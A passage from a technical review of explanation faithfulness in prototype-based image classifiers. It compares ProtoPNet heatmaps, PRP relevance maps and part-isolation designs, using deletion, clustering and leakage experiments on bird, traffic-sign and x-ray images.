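The enlargement draws each grid position over a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the backbone computes the features at that position from a much larger area. Many of its layers compute each output from a 3 by 3 block of the previous layer's outputs. After one such layer, an output depends on 3 by 3 pixels, and after two, on 5 by 5. The area grows faster each time the network halves the resolution, because neighbouring positions then lie twice as far apart in the image. Once the grid has shrunk to 7 by 7 positions, neighbours are 32 pixels apart, and each further 3 by 3 layer widens the area by 64 pixels. Four such layers widen it by 256 pixels, which is more than the width of the image.

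The heatmap can also highlight regions that did not affect the prediction, because ProtoPNet enlarges the whole grid of 49 similarities although only the highest one enters the class score. ProtoTree first sets all but the highest similarity to zero, but it still draws that one in a fixed place.

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested whether a prototype's score can change when only pixels outside the highlighted area change. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest similarity score and drew its box, the smallest rectangle around the top 10% of values in the enlarged map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each designed to lower the prototype's score, which could fall only if it depended on those pixels.

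The experiments covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two relatives of ProtoPNet (TesNet and ProtoPool). TesNet compares vectors by projecting one onto the other instead of measuring the distance between them, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Network | Drop in the prototype's score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
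| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

In ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 prototypes from other classes overtook the attacked one. The box also moved, and its overlap with the original box (intersection over union) averaged 76% for ProtoPNet and 68% for ProtoPool.

These figures are for a worst case, because Sacha and colleagues searched for the most harmful change to the surroundings. An ordinary change of background might have much less effect. But a user who sees a box will usually assume that the evidence is inside it, and the experiment shows that this assumption can be wrong.

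Two changes to training reduced the problem. The first was to cover random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. For ProtoPNet, this reduced the drop in the score from 23.7% to 5.0%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose to 78.6%. The second was to add a penalty that grows with the difference between two similarity maps, one from the full training image and one from the same image with everything outside a prototype's highlighted area blacked out. With both changes, the drop was 1.7% and accuracy was 76.5%. ProtoPool's drop shrank much less, from 11.2% to 8.4%. Random masking also brings deletion tests closer to meeting Madsen and colleagues' validity condition.

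### How PRP divides the score

Gautam and colleagues keep ProtoPNet's prediction and change only how the heatmap is drawn. Their method, PRP, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to audit their classifiers. PRP starts with one prototype's similarity score for one image and distributes that score back to the pixels in three stages.

The first stage assigns the whole score to the grid position that best matched the prototype. The other 48 positions get nothing, because ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity.

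The second stage divides the score among the channels at that position. A channel is one of the 128 numbers in the feature vector. If d_c is the squared difference between the feature vector and the prototype in channel c, that channel receives

score × [1 / (d_c + ε)] / [sum of 1 / (d_k + ε) over all channels k]

where ε is the same small constant as in ProtoPNet's similarity formula, 0.0001. A channel therefore gets more of the score the more closely it matches the prototype.

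In the earlier stop-sign example, the lettering prototype had a squared distance of 0.01 and a similarity score of 4.6. Suppose the vectors have only three channels, whose shares of that distance are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Leaving out ε, the inverses of these shares are 10, 2.5 and 2, which add up to 14.5. The first channel receives 10/14.5 of the 4.6 score, or about 3.2, and the other two receive about 0.8 and 0.6.

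This rule divides the score among channels only by how closely the new image's vector matches the prototype's, so a channel whose feature is almost absent from both gets a large share. With the actual value of ε, a fourth channel that matched exactly would get about 88% of the score in this example, even if its value were zero in both vectors.

In the third stage, PRP passes each channel's share back through the backbone, layer by layer. It divides a unit's share among the inputs that raised the unit's value, in proportion to how much they raised it, and assigns nothing to inputs that lowered it. Suppose a unit has a share of 2 and its inputs contributed +3, +1 and −2. The first input receives 1.5, the second 0.5 and the third nothing. At the first layer, PRP uses a slightly different rule that takes into account the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. The result is a map with a value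 for every pixel.

Unlike an enlarged map of a single grid position, a PRP map can mark several separate areas. For one stop-sign prototype, the PRP map marked both the yellow square and the letters "ST".

Gautam and colleagues also trained ProtoPNet on the PASCAL VOC photographs, where some of the horse pictures carry a copyright watermark. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's own heatmap highlighted a corner containing both the watermark and grass, so a user could not tell which mattered. The PRP map marked parts of the watermark's text. When the researchers sorted the horse prototypes by their PRP maps, they found groups for the horse's mouth, its legs, the rider and the watermark, and one for background that they considered insignificant. Unlike for the yellow square, they do not report accuracy with and without the watermark, so the maps are the only evidence that this network relied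 on it. The deep network in Lapuschkin and colleagues' audit did not rely on the watermark.

### Do the maps find the right pixels?

To compare PRP with ProtoPNet's heatmaps, Gautam and colleagues ran the relevance ordering test on the network trained with the square on half of the stop signs. They recorded each prototype's similarity score and the class score for 50 randomly chosen clean stop signs, and averaged the results over images and prototypes. They then repeated the test with the square added to the same 50 images.

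The prototype's score rose faster with PRP's ordering than with ProtoPNet's, both with and without the square. The class score also rose faster. Gautam and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The comparison also favours PRP in one respect, because it tracks the highest similarity in the grid, which is the value PRP traces. ProtoPNet's heatmap includes the 48 similarities that the network discards.

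In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) independently tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on photographs of birds and cars. They blacked out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1% of the image and measured how much of the similarity score remained at the original grid position. They stopped at 2% because larger holes might have made the network behave erratically. They also tested SmoothGrads, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

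A shorter account of the study, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds a random ordering for comparison. The table gives the average fraction of the score that remained for patches of test images, with a ResNet50 backbone. A value of 1 means removing the pixels had no effect, so lower is better.

| Network and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
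|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The enlarged map did worst of the three methods in every case, and for ProtoTree it was only slightly better than chance. It trailed by less on the cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of a cropped photograph and is harder to miss. PRP did best in all four rows, but SmoothGrads was slightly better for a ProtoPNet with a VGG19 backbone. The results varied widely between patches. For ProtoTree on birds, PRP's average of 0.65 has a standard deviation of 0.34, so a user can't rely on every map.

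Xu-Darme and colleagues then removed up to 10% of the image in PRP's order, to estimate how large an area a prototype's score depends on. For ProtoPNet with ResNet50, the score fell below a fifth of its original value before they had removed 2% of the pixels, or about one 32 by 32 square. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, the same drop took about 7%, or roughly 3,500 pixels. This seems to conflict with an earlier result. Sacha and colleagues found that a related backbone, VGG16, made ProtoPNet's score less sensitive to pixels outside the box (a drop of 7.0% instead of 23.7%). They suggest that this is because each VGG feature draws on a smaller area of the input. The two studies use different versions of both backbones and measure different things, so their results don't show which backbone relies on more local evidence.

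### A false impression of bias

A misplaced heatmap can hide a shortcut by missing the artifact, or make a network appear to use a shortcut when it doesn't. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured the second error with the bird photographs, which come with an outline of each bird. They took the 2% of pixels that each method ranked highest and counted the patch as background if less than 5% of those pixels lay on the bird.

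| Network | Patches | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | Prototypes | 35.4% | 8.7% | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree | Test images | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19) | Prototypes | 15.4% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet (VGG19) | Test images | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |

A user who trusted ProtoTree's own pictures would conclude that over a third of its prototypes represented background, but according to PRP only one did. In one example, the enlarged maps appeared to show ProtoTree comparing tree branches, while the PRP maps also included the bird.

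This comparison alone doesn't prove that PRP is right. A method that outlined the most conspicuous object in every photograph would also get close to 0%, whatever the network used, and Petsiuk and colleagues' road example shows the danger of rewarding heatmaps for staying on the object. The support for PRP comes from the deletion results. When Xu-Darme and colleagues removed the pixels that ProtoTree's own pictures highlighted, the similarity scores barely changed, so those pictures highlighted the wrong location whether or not PRP is right.

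The result casts doubt on Nauta and colleagues' interpretation of a green-leaf prototype in ProtoTree as a bias. The network may have used the leaf, but the prototype's picture came from the enlargement method that fails these tests. The network could instead have responded to a feature of the bird, with the highlight misplaced onto the leaf.

The problem probably extends to other networks. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that TesNet, ProtoPool and two other designs reuse ProtoPNet's code, including the enlargement. Some later work uses PRP instead. Schlinge and colleagues, for example, use it to draw the prototypes of all three networks they evaluate.

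### Finding the images that contain the artifact

Deleting prototypes had failed, so Gautam and colleagues tried to clean the training data instead. They planned to use the PRP maps to find the images with the square, remove them and retrain the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), a method for finding patterns in heatmaps, and used it to discover the padding around the aeroplane pictures. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps, links each one to similar ones, and divides them into groups with few links between them. It uses one heatmap per image, but ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class, so PRP produces ten heatmaps per image. Gautam and colleagues treated these as ten views of the same object. Co-Reg, one of several existing algorithms for clustering this kind of data, groups the images separately in each view and adjusts the groupings until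 they agree.

Each algorithm divided the images of the affected class into two groups. The table gives the percentage of images placed in the correct group, followed by the F1 score for the images with the square. The F1 score combines the share of those images that the algorithm found with the share of the images it flagged that had the square. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Square on 50% of stop signs | Square on 20% | Backdoor |
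|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Reg, ten PRP maps | 99.57% (0.99) | 94.54% (0.86) | 99.42% (0.98) |
| SpRAy, one ordinary relevance map | 64.66% (0.45) | 72.91% (0.04) | 97.61% (0.91) |
| SpRAy, ten PRP maps joined together | 53.59% (0.68) | 76.29% (0.08) | 80.23% (0.02) |

(The text of the paper gives 59.12% instead of 53.59% for the joined maps.)

The percentages alone make SpRAy look better than it is. If 20% of the images have the square, a method that put every image in the clean group would be right 80% of the time. SpRAy's F1 scores of 0.04 and 0.08 show that it found hardly any of the images with the square. The F1 score of 0.68 in the first column is no better. Gautam and colleagues give the full counts for a similar result, in which SpRAy used only prototype 7's maps. It put all 696 images with the square in one group, along with 643 of the 696 clean ones. This barely divides the images,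 yet the F1 score is again 0.68.

SpRAy reached 97.61% accuracy on the backdoor data. Gautam and colleagues explain that the ordinary relevance map starts from the class score and so includes negative evidence connected with the stop-sign class, which makes the altered images stand out. The accuracy may also be high because the backdoor problem is easier. In the affected class, "speed limit", every image with the square is a photograph of a stop sign, so an algorithm could separate these images from the rest by the shape of the sign or the word "STOP" without detecting the square. With a Clever Hans artifact, both groups contain stop signs, so those features wouldn't separate them.

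Ten PRP maps with the right algorithm can separate the images, but the results don't show that PRP's precision was the reason. SpRAy failed on the same ten maps, so the choice of algorithm made a large difference. The five multi-view algorithms ranged from 67.53% to 100% on the 50% data, and the one that reached 100% there reached only 78.57% on the backdoor. Running these algorithms on ProtoPNet's enlarged heatmaps would have shown how much PRP contributed, but Gautam and colleagues do not report doing so.

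Gautam and colleagues also knew that there was one artifact and that two groups would be enough. A developer with real data would have to choose the number of groups, look through them and recognise what the images in one of them had in common. Removing the images with the artifact does not work when every training image of a class has it, because none would remain. When only some do, the decisive test would be to retrain the network on the cleaned data and measure its accuracy on images with and without the square. Gautam and colleagues do not report this test.

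### Ten prototypes and one square

Gautam and colleagues applied PRP to the network trained with the square on half of the stop signs. On a test image with the square, the maps of all ten stop-sign prototypes marked it, seven of them strongly. They conclude that all the prototypes take the square into account. But the network still recognised 94.6% of the stop signs without the square, so at least some of the prototypes must also respond to other features.

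The two findings are compatible if the prototypes respond to several features. A PRP map shows where a prototype's score on one image came from, but not what the score would have been without the square. Suppose a prototype scores 5.0 on a sign with the square, and PRP traces 4.0 of this to the square. On the same sign without the square, the best match might move to the lettering and score 4.5. The square would then account for 80% of the score in the map, although removing it would lower the score by only 10%.

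Some of Gautam and colleagues' results support this reading. The three highest-scoring prototypes on a stop sign without the square (10, 2 and 4) were among the seven that marked the square strongly when it was present. When the researchers sorted the prototypes by their PRP maps, they found one group for the square, one for the lettering and one for the corners of the sign.

The other possibility is that PRP marks the square too readily. In the ordering test, prototypes 6 and 8 had high similarity scores even for random noise, so Gautam and colleagues considered them to have learned nothing specific. Yet the PRP maps for these two prototypes also marked the square, though less strongly than most. So a conspicuous yellow patch might show up in the map of any prototype, even one that does not respond to it in particular.

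Two measurements would help to decide between these possibilities. An experimenter could remove the square from an otherwise unchanged photograph and compare the drop in each prototype's score with the share of the score that PRP assigns to the square. The experimenter could also run the control for planted artifacts described earlier, drawing PRP maps of the same images for a network trained without the square. Gautam and colleagues report neither measurement. Their conclusion is better supported in the backdoored network, where 99% of stop signs with the square were misclassified and deleting the one suspicious prototype changed little.

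### The dispute over propagation rules

PRP is itself a post-hoc method. Gautam and colleagues can fairly say that the prototypes and their weights remain part of the prediction. But a user needs the pictures to spot an artifact, and PRP, which produces them, is the kind of method that Rudin wanted self-explaining networks to replace.

A more specific objection concerns the rules PRP uses to divide the score. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) reports that Adebayo and colleagues applied the model-randomisation test to several methods of this kind. Randomising the weights completely changed the networks' decisions but barely changed the maps. Zheng and colleagues find this behaviour in the rule that PRP uses in the convolutional layers, which passes relevance only to inputs with a positive contribution.

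Sixt and colleagues proposed one explanation. Passing only positive shares backwards means multiplying at every layer by a matrix with no negative numbers, and a long chain of such matrices gives nearly the same result whatever the starting point. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its share to the input directly below it and 40% to the other. If one unit starts with the whole share, the split is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three, so the result soon barely depends on which unit it started from.

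| Starting shares | After one layer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.504 and 0.496 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

After three layers, the map hardly depends on where the score began. If this happened in PRP, two prototypes that matched at the same grid position would get almost the same map, even if they responded to different features there.

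Zheng and colleagues offer a different explanation, which also covers methods that do not multiply by positive matrices. A ReLU unit is active only when its weights point less than 90 degrees away from its input. If a rule adds up the weights of many active units and leaves out the negative terms, the parts perpendicular to the input cancel and the sum resembles the input. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer, many units, and random weights that favour no direction. In a second theorem, under somewhat different conditions, they show how the resemblance carries over from one layer to the next. This still happens when the upper layers have random weights, so the map continues to resemble the image.

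On this account, the failed test is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems. In an untrained VGG16 network, the maps reproduced most of the image. In a trained one, they kept the outline of the bird but lost the leaves and branches in the background, because the background no longer activated the upper layers. The maps therefore depend on what the network learned. Zheng and colleagues interpret them as showing the information that the network uses, and reject the usual view that they score the importance of each pixel.

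Zheng and colleagues tested their theory of why the maps stay the same when the upper layers are randomised against two rivals. Sixt and colleagues' account implies that no change to the upper layers should affect the map. But when Zheng and colleagues set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. Binder and colleagues had defended the methods by arguing that a network's decisions rest mainly on its largest activations, which randomising the upper layers tends to preserve. Zheng and colleagues traced the largest 10% and the smallest 10% of the active units back separately. From the upper layers, both produced nearly the same map, so large activations do not seem to explain why the maps stay the same. Other researchers have replied that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task and on how the experimenter processes the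 maps beforehand.

If Zheng and colleagues' interpretation applies to PRP, a PRP map can show that information about the square reached the upper layers, but it may not show which prototype responded to it. The removal tests don't resolve this, because high-scoring pixels feed many active units and removing them disrupts most of what the network computes, including the score of almost any prototype. Zheng and colleagues did not study PRP or any other prototype network, so applying their interpretation here is an inference from related methods. In PRP, the starting position and the division among channels also differ between prototypes, which may preserve some differences between their maps.

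Xu-Darme and colleagues excluded guided backpropagation from their comparison because of Adebayo and colleagues' results, but they kept PRP. Zheng and colleagues place guided backpropagation and PRP's main rule in the same family, so the same doubt applies to both. Neither Gautam and colleagues nor Xu-Darme and colleagues report a randomisation test of PRP. For the traffic signs, an experimenter could replace the ten stop-sign prototypes with random vectors, leave the backbone unchanged, and redraw the maps. If the new maps also marked the square, the original maps would not be evidence that the learned prototypes had responded to it.

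## Evidence that comes from outside the highlighted region

An explanation can be unfaithful even when its heatmap is placed correctly. In ProtoViT, for example, the features at a correctly marked patch may contain information from elsewhere in the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* calls an explanation region-faithful if the network computes the evidence credited to a region from that region alone. Information that reaches a region's features from anywhere else is leakage.

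### How self-attention mixes the image

In a convolutional network, the area that a feature draws on grows layer by layer, while a vision transformer can combine information from the whole image in its first layer. For each patch, a self-attention layer computes weights over all the patches, including the patch itself. These weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the patches' vectors match after a learned transformation. The layer uses the weights to average the patches' transformed vectors, then adds the result to the patch's own vector.

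Suppose one number in each patch's vector stands for "yellow", and it is 1 for the patch with the sticker and 0 for a patch with lettering. Ignoring the learned transformation, if the layer gives the sticker patch a weight of 0.3 when it updates the lettering patch, the lettering patch's value becomes 0.3, although none of its pixels are yellow. Part of the lettering's match with a prototype may then come from the sticker. The network repeats this mixing in every layer, often a dozen times or more.

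### The isolation audit

*Keeping Parts Honest* introduces a test of how much transformer-based classifiers depend on leakage. The researchers encode each region in the explanation in isolation, passing only its own patches and a few extra vectors that belong to no patch through the transformer. They delete the other patches from the input sequence instead of blacking them out. They measure accuracy with the trained weights unchanged, then retrain the last layers under isolation and measure it again.

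Two further measures use altered images. Let eₙ(x) be the evidence that the explanation attributes to region n in the full image x. Let xₙ be the image with only region n kept, and x₋ₙ the image with only region n removed. The researchers fill the removed areas with the mean colour, a blurred copy or noise.

cross-part conflation = sum of |eₙ(xₙ) − eₙ(x)| / sum of |eₙ(x)|

retained evidence = sum of |eₙ(x₋ₙ)| / sum of |eₙ(x)|

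Suppose an explanation divides a stop sign into three parts.

| Part | Evidence in the full image | Evidence with only this part left | Evidence with this part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top edge | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Lettering | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bottom edge | 3 | 1 | 3 |

With only one part left, the evidence changes by 2, 0 and 2, so the conflation is 4/10, or 40%. With the part removed, its evidence in the explanation is still 3, 2 and 3, so the retained evidence is 8/10, or 80%.

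Conflation is always zero for a region-faithful network. Retained evidence can be above zero even then, because the filler may look slightly like the part. A network that gave every part a score of 3 on every image would have no leakage and zero conflation, but its retained evidence would be 100%. Conflation is therefore the more specific measure of leakage, while retained evidence reflects more generally whether a part's score depends on the part.

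The researchers audited five part-based and prototype networks on photographs of 200 bird species: ProtoPNet, ProtoViT, ProtoPFormer (a prototype network designed for transformers), PDiscoFormer (which learns to divide the object into a fixed set of parts) and a network by Zhu and colleagues that builds part prototypes from a pretrained model's features. They also tested a sum-of-parts model and their own design, IsoPartFormer. The conflation and retained evidence figures below are for the mean-colour filler. The last column shows the rank correlation between each part's contribution according to the explanation and the actual effect of removing that part.

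| Network | Accuracy | Isolated | Retrained | Conflation | Retained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 49.0% | 83.7% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 33.9% | 83.7% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 82.5% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 42.8% | 66.0% | 0.34 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% | 20.7% | 85.6% | 0.23 |
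| Sum-of-parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.94 |

(For IsoPartFormer, the first accuracy is for a version with ordinary attention, and the 91.9% is for the isolated design.)

ProtoViT did barely better than random guessing, which would get 0.5% right. The researchers argue that their procedure did not cause this drop in accuracy, because ProtoViT reached 44.8% when they used their own parts as its regions. But this also suggests that much of the drop came from the small size of ProtoViT's regions. Each of its prototypes matches only a few patches, which may not show enough of a bird to identify the species.

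IsoPartFormer's correlation of 0.94 follows almost directly from its design. If the parts can't influence each other, removing one can change only its own contribution and those of the pairs it belongs to. The low correlations of the other networks are more informative, because a user would naturally read a part's contribution as how much the prediction depends on it.

These figures do not carry over to the ProtoPNet in Gautam and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, because it had a convolutional backbone and the audited ProtoPNet had a transformer. For convolutional backbones, the closest evidence is Sacha and colleagues' experiment with changes outside the highlighted box.

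### Are isolated regions just unfamiliar?

Like other removal tests, the audit gives the network unfamiliar inputs, such as a wing without the rest of the bird. The first accuracy drop therefore reflects both the loss of leaked information and errors caused by the unfamiliar inputs.

Retraining gives some indication of how much of each drop came from losing information found only outside the highlighted region. PDiscoFormer lost 32.9 points under isolation but regained 29.2 after retraining, so most of its drop did not come from losing such information. ProtoPNet regained only 11.7 of 40.3 points, and ProtoViT only 14.7 of 81.8. These two and ProtoPFormer had a smaller backbone than the others, which may have limited their recovery.

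As with the ROAR benchmark, the retrained accuracy shows how well the design can classify from isolated regions, not what the original network used. Retraining can also fix unrelated problems. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer's accuracy rose from 50.6% in its original form to 84.7% after retraining under isolation. Removing information can't explain that gain. The researchers had tried both PDiscoFormer's training settings and their own, and kept whichever did better.

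The measures based on altered pixels are also open to the objection about unfamiliar inputs, but the researchers trained a control version of IsoPartFormer with the same parts and ordinary attention. Its conflation was 20.4%, compared with zero for the isolated version, so the leakage came from attention rather than from the choice of parts. The conflation also remained when they altered the pixels with blur or noise instead of the mean colour.

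A swap test avoided blank regions by replacing one part of a bird, car or aircraft with the same part from an image of another class, so that every part still showed real image content. In IsoPartFormer, the contribution of the replaced part pointed to the donor's class in 57 to 80% of cases and to the original class in at most 0.5%. No other part's contribution changed by more than 0.044. This is strong evidence that IsoPartFormer isolates its parts, but it doesn't show how much the other networks leak.

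### Leakage between parts of one object

Much research on shortcuts concerns the background, as when a network recognises cows by the pasture. Removing the background does not stop information leaking between parts of the object. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much information the features of one part contain about the others. Metonymy means using one thing to stand for another connected with it, and here the features of a bird's head may stand for the whole bird.

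They took pretrained vision transformers, extracted the features of one part at a time, and trained a linear classifier on them to predict attributes of all the parts. The features of the head should be good for predicting the shape of the bill and less good for predicting the colour of the wings. Part specificity measures this difference. For the attributes of the head, it is

average precision using the head's features − average precision using the features of other parts

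where 1 is perfect precision. The final score is the average over all parts. If the head's features predict its attributes with a precision of 0.40, and the features of the other parts predict the same attributes with 0.37, the part specificity for the head is 0.03.

A low score does not prove leakage, because the attributes themselves may be correlated. Someone who sees a black wing can reasonably guess that the head is black too. To separate the two effects, Aniraj and colleagues computed the score in two ways. Late masking passes the whole image through the transformer and then averages the vectors inside the part's outline, as many part-based networks do. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, so no information can leak. Success in predicting the head from the wing under early masking therefore reflects real correlations, and the gap between the two scores reflects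 leakage.

| Pretrained network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking gave a higher score for all seven networks on which both could be tried. The reported increase is about threefold for birds and tenfold for faces, but the threefold figure is generous, because the increase for birds ranged from 1.2 times for MAE to 3.7 times for DINOv3. Scores under early masking are lower for birds than for faces, probably because a bird's head and wings often share a colour, while wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling.

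Unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain these results. If isolated parts merely produced poor features, predictions from the correct part would also get worse, and the difference between correct and incorrect parts would probably not grow.

Training that encourages local features helped only a little. SAM, a network trained to outline objects, had the highest late-masking score on faces (0.094), but this was far below what early masking achieved. On birds, SAM scored only 0.017.

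Aniraj and colleagues also used chest x-rays on which radiologists had marked the area of each finding. They counted how often the part that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the marked area. With RAD-DINO, a transformer trained on chest x-rays, the two overlapped in 53% of cases under late masking and 62% under early masking. Even under early masking, which prevents leakage, the most predictive part did not overlap the marked area in 38% of cases.

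They then built a two-stage network. The first stage uses the whole image to divide the object into parts, and the second encodes each part separately. On the x-rays, the overlap rose from 58% for the first stage alone to 76% for the best two-stage version. This improvement is hard to interpret, because the measure counts even the slightest overlap and the two-stage network also learned larger parts. The single-stage network often concentrated on the left lung, while the best two-stage version covered both lungs and so was more likely to touch the marked area. The comparison between 53% and 62% is more reliable, because both figures use the same set of parts.

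Keeping the parts separate made the network about half as fast and lowered its accuracy. On the x-rays, the score fell from 87.6 to 81.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Average precision fell from 72.0% to 63.5% for faces, but only from 34.7% to 34.2% for birds. Aniraj and colleagues found that adding the predictions of both stages made the network more accurate than the single-stage version on all three datasets, with a score of 88.4 on the x-rays. They conclude that users need not choose between accuracy and interpretability, but the combined prediction is no longer region-faithful because the first stage's prediction contains leaked information. A hospital that needs to know which region the evidence came from would have to use the second stage alone, which scored 81.0.

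### Designs that restrict the evidence

BagNet prevents leakage between distant patches by limiting how much of the image each feature can draw on. Brendel and Bethge built it by replacing many of the 3 by 3 layers in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with 1 by 1 layers. A 1 by 1 layer combines the numbers at a single position, so it does not widen the area of the image that a feature draws on. Each final feature depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, according to the version. The network computes class scores for every patch separately and averages them. Changing two areas further apart than the width of a patch therefore changes the class score by exactly the sum of the two separate effects.

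Brendel and Bethge point out that BagNet ignores how parts are arranged, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. Reducing the patches from 33 to 17 pixels lowered BagNet's top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 87.6% to about 80.5%. BagNet was also slower than an ordinary ResNet-50, processing 155 images per second compared with 570.

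B-cos networks divide the class score exactly over the pixels, but they do not restrict where the evidence comes from. In Böhle and colleagues' formula, the output is W(x)x, so the weights W(x) depend on the image as well. A B-cos layer multiplies each unit's output by

|cos(input, weights)|^(B − 1)

where the cosine measures how closely the unit's input matches the direction of its weights, and B is a constant, typically 2. A poor match therefore gives a very small output. In the transformer version, W(x) also includes the attention weights, which the network computes from all the patches.

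Suppose the pixels of a stop sign's outline contribute 5 points when a sticker is present but 2 when it is absent, because the sticker changes their weights. The explanation for the image with the sticker attributes all 5 points to the outline. If someone removes the sticker, the score falls by the sticker's contribution plus 3 of the points attributed to the outline. The contributions add up to the class score in both images, but they don't predict the effect of removing the sticker.

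Böhle and colleagues tested their explanations on grids of photographs from different classes, measuring how much of the positive evidence for a class fell on the photograph of that class. They ran transformers on overlapping windows the size of a single photograph, because a whole grid would have been too unlike the training images. This was reasonable, but it also kept attention from spanning the whole grid, so the test shows little about leakage in B-cos transformers.

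B-cos networks lose more accuracy on some tasks than on others. Böhle and colleagues' best networks classified over 80% of ImageNet images correctly, similar to ordinary networks. In the bird species comparison in *Keeping Parts Honest*, a B-cos transformer reached 75.1% accuracy, less than any of the part-based and prototype networks scored before isolation.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) explains why very small units of evidence limit accuracy. Suppose the correct score is 1 when a sign has both the right outline and the right lettering, and 0 otherwise. A model that adds a contribution a for the outline and b for the lettering would need a = 0 when only the outline is right, b = 0 when only the lettering is right, and a + b = 1 when both are. No values satisfy all three conditions, and the total error over the three cases is at least 1. A model that can treat the outline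 and the lettering as one group gets all three cases right. The paper proves a lower limit on the error for a larger family of such problems, and shows that a model with suitable groups can reach zero error.

Their sum-of-parts model chooses groups of patches for each image. Each group contains the 20% of patches with the highest scores in one of up to 20 attention maps. The model blanks out everything else, runs an ordinary pretrained classifier on each group separately, and adds the results:

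class score = c₁·h(group 1) + c₂·h(group 2) + …

Here h is the pretrained classifier's score, and the weights c add up to 1, with many of them zero. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, the model misclassified 26.7% of images, compared with 9.7% for the classifier it was built from and 50.1% for BagNet. With 20 groups, the model runs the classifier 20 times, although You et al. found that five groups did about as well.

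The model computes each group's score from that group alone, but it uses the whole image to choose the groups and their weights. It could therefore encode the class in its choice of patches, as in Azzolin et al.'s graph networks. You et al. tested for this by training another network to predict the class from the groups' outlines, without any pixels. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% and 10.7% for outlines derived from two post-hoc methods. This is good evidence that the outlines did not reveal the class, but the test did not cover the weights.

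The weights may explain why the sum-of-parts model had almost no conflation in the audit but a correlation of only 0.04 between claimed and actual effects. Suppose two groups each give "stop" a score of 10, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their claimed contributions are then 7 and 3 points. If the model shifts all the weight to the second group when the first is removed, the class score stays at 10, even though the first group's claimed contribution was 7. You et al. report much better results on their own insertion and deletion tests, where their model outperformed all the others on ImageNet. Neither study measured how the weights changed when a group was removed.

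IsoPartFormer uses the same parts, such as the head or a wing, for every image. It finds six parts without human labels, passes each through the transformer on its own, and compares the result with each class's prototype of that part. It also encodes all 15 pairs of parts and reports their contributions separately. In the example of the outline and the lettering, the explanation could show the contribution of the two together. Encoding the pairs raised accuracy on birds by 0.8 points, and by 2.9 points on the images where individual parts were most ambiguous.

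Isolation lowered IsoPartFormer's accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by 0.7 to 3.2 points, compared with the same network with ordinary attention. The paper claims a higher average accuracy over 11 datasets than the networks that leak. This is true of the version with the largest backbone, which averaged 94.3%. With a backbone the same size as that of the best competitor, Zhu and colleagues' network, IsoPartFormer averaged 93.0%, compared with 93.7% for that network.

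The same experiments suggest that training for accuracy makes leakage worse. With ordinary attention and fixed backbone weights, conflation was 8.2%. Training the last layers raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.6% and conflation to 20.4%. A developer who selects networks by accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose those that leak.

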